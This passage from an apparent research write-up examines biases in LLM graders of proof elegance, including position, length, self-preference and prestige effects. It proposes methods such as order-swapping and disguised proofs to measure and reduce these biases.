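Even when both proofs are correct, the verdict can depend on which one comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM graders compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of the pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, which is also ProofRank's grader, and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Random verdicts would reverse on 50% of pairs on average, so a high rate may come from random choices as well as a preference for one position.

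To separate the two, researchers can check whether one position wins more often. Ulusan and colleagues found that most graders favoured the first proof. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% of the time when it came second. The intercept γ in ProofRank's Bradley–Terry model corrects for this kind of pull. If D is the correct proof's advantage in strength, and is the same for every pair, then

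D + γ = ln(0.850 / 0.150) = 1.73

D − γ = ln(0.697 / 0.303) = 0.83

Solving these gives D = 1.28 and γ = 0.45. Without this pull, the grader would choose the correct proof 78% of the time.

An order effect of this size matters most when the proofs are close in quality. If they are equally good, the one in first place wins 61% of the time. If one is much better, say D = 3, moving it from first to second place lowers its chance of winning only from 97% to 93%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also reports that order effects are strongest when the candidates are close in quality. Comparisons of elegance will often be this close, since both proofs are correct and may differ only slightly.

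The intercept corrects the ratings as a whole but doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong. It also assumes that order has the same effect on every pair. *DIAL* (2026), which traces such corrections back to work from 1977, notes that sensitivity to order varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. For a single pair, it is safer to ask the grader in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of queries and might produce many ties for elegance.

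Absolute ratings avoid the problem of which proof comes first, but they have other order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that LLMs tend to choose scores at certain positions in a rubric's list of options. For most models, averaging over just a few random orders of the options reduced this error. When one prompt asks about several criteria, their order also changes the scores, so a proof's elegance score could depend on whether the prompt asks about clarity first.

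### Length and polish

LLM graders tend to favour longer, more detailed answers, even when the extra detail doesn't improve them. When grading elegance, they could also favour shorter proofs, because people associate elegance with brevity. Either bias would cause mistakes, since a longer proof can be more elegant than a shorter one, as in ProofRank's rook problem, or just more repetitive.

Formatting may have a small effect too. In Gonzalez and colleagues' data, the scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so LaTeX density accounts for about 3% of the variation in each model's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores didn't show this pattern, as they should have if better proofs simply contained more formulas.

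The shortened solutions behind ProofRank's conciseness measure could be used to test whether length affects ratings of elegance. Petrov and colleagues found that 94.1% of them were fully equivalent to the originals. Because the argument is the same, a grader comparing the two versions for elegance should usually declare a tie, and a consistent preference for either would reveal an effect of length. The test would not work for clarity, because shortening a proof can make its central idea easier to find by removing repetition or harder to find by removing explanation.

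Researchers could also reduce the effect by having one LLM rewrite both proofs in the same style and at about the same level of detail before a second LLM compares them. They would then have to check the rewritten proofs for new errors.

### Preference for a model's own writing

LLM graders tend to be kinder to text that they or related models wrote. This is hard to demonstrate for elegance, since a model's own proofs might really be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes given tests. They measured how often each grader wrongly passed a failed answer and calculated

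ratio = (error rate on its own failures) / (average error rate on unrelated models' failures)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tasks it was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5's ratio makes its bias look worse than it is, because it compares two small error rates. But self-preference also appeared on medical conversations, where many of the criteria were subjective. After adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of models did. The bias was worse for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy, so it may also be a problem when models grade elegance.

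In mathematics, the evidence points to a milder bias towards a model's own work. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated that grading a proof from the grader's own model family changed the score by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four LLMs they examined were least accurate on their own proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of all the proofs in the test. In ProofRank, GPT-OSS-120B graded its own solutions along with those of the other models, but it ranked eighth of 13 on computational ease and among the last three on cognitive simplicity, so any bias towards its own solutions wasn't enough to rank it highly.

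Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference in pairwise comparisons, possibly because a grader recognises its own answer more easily next to another one. But pairwise comparison matched people's judgements best in ProofRank, and in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiments it worked better than scoring when o4-mini had to pick a correct proof from several attempts.

Ratings depend on authorship labels as well as style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that LLM graders scored identical material 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label attributed it to the grader than when the label named another source. The gap appeared in all four qualities in the experiment, including originality. The true author made no significant difference to the scores.

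It is therefore important to hide the author's name, and best to use a grader from a model family that wrote neither proof. A panel of graders from several families is another option, though Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Fame and the recognition test

Pure mathematicians rated a proof more highly when they knew it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, and prestige also affects the scores LLM graders give. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), LLMs reviewed identical papers with one sentence added about where they came from. Attributing a paper to a "world-leading lab" raised its score by an average of 0.25 points, while attributing it to a "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72.

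*Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that LLM reviewers favoured prestigious institutions and senior authors, sometimes enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Some of these preferences appeared only in the probabilities the model assigned to the possible scores, not in the final ratings. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites evidence that telling the grader to be fair often reduces bias only superficially.

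These experiments used research papers, from which researchers can remove the authors' names. A famous proof is harder to anonymise, because a model that has read Euclid's proof and centuries of praise for it can recognise the proof without his name. If the model calls the proof elegant, it may be judging the argument or repeating that praise.

Disguising the proofs could separate these explanations. Researchers would choose theorems that have both a celebrated proof and a less well-known one, and rewrite both proofs in unfamiliar notation and new wording. The grader would compare the originals and, in a separate conversation, the disguised versions. Suppose the celebrated proof wins 80% of the comparisons between originals but only 60% between disguised versions. Some of that drop may occur because strange notation makes any two proofs harder to tell apart. Researchers should estimate this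 effect by repeating the procedure with pairs in which neither proof is famous. If the preferred proof's win rate there falls from 80% to 75%, fame probably accounts for about 15 of the 20 points.

Changing the letters will often be too weak a disguise. Any model trained on Zagier's proof would probably recognise x² + 4yz = p in other letters, particularly if the rule with three cases follows. Using the same idea to prove a less famous theorem is a stronger disguise. For example, the pairing proof of the sum formula also works for the total size S of all the subsets of a set with n elements. Each subset is paired with its complement, the set of elements left out, and together they have n elements. Adding n for each of the 2ⁿ subsets counts every subset twice, so 2S = n·2ⁿ and S = n·2ⁿ⁻¹. Induction can prove this formula too, so the grader can compare pairing with induction for both theorems.

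An idea may be more elegant in one setting than in another, so mathematicians should compare the same versions the grader sees and check that each disguised proof is still correct and not needlessly awkward. After each verdict, researchers should also ask the grader whether it recognises the proof and where it comes from. If it still identifies the celebrated proof, an unchanged preference shows little about whether reputation influenced the verdict. The test needs dozens of theorems, because repeated questions about one proof would measure only the effect of that proof's reputation.

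Researchers who only want to keep a proof's fame from affecting its rating can use proofs written after the grader's training data ends. The training data can't include opinions of these proofs, though a new proof may still reuse a celebrated idea.
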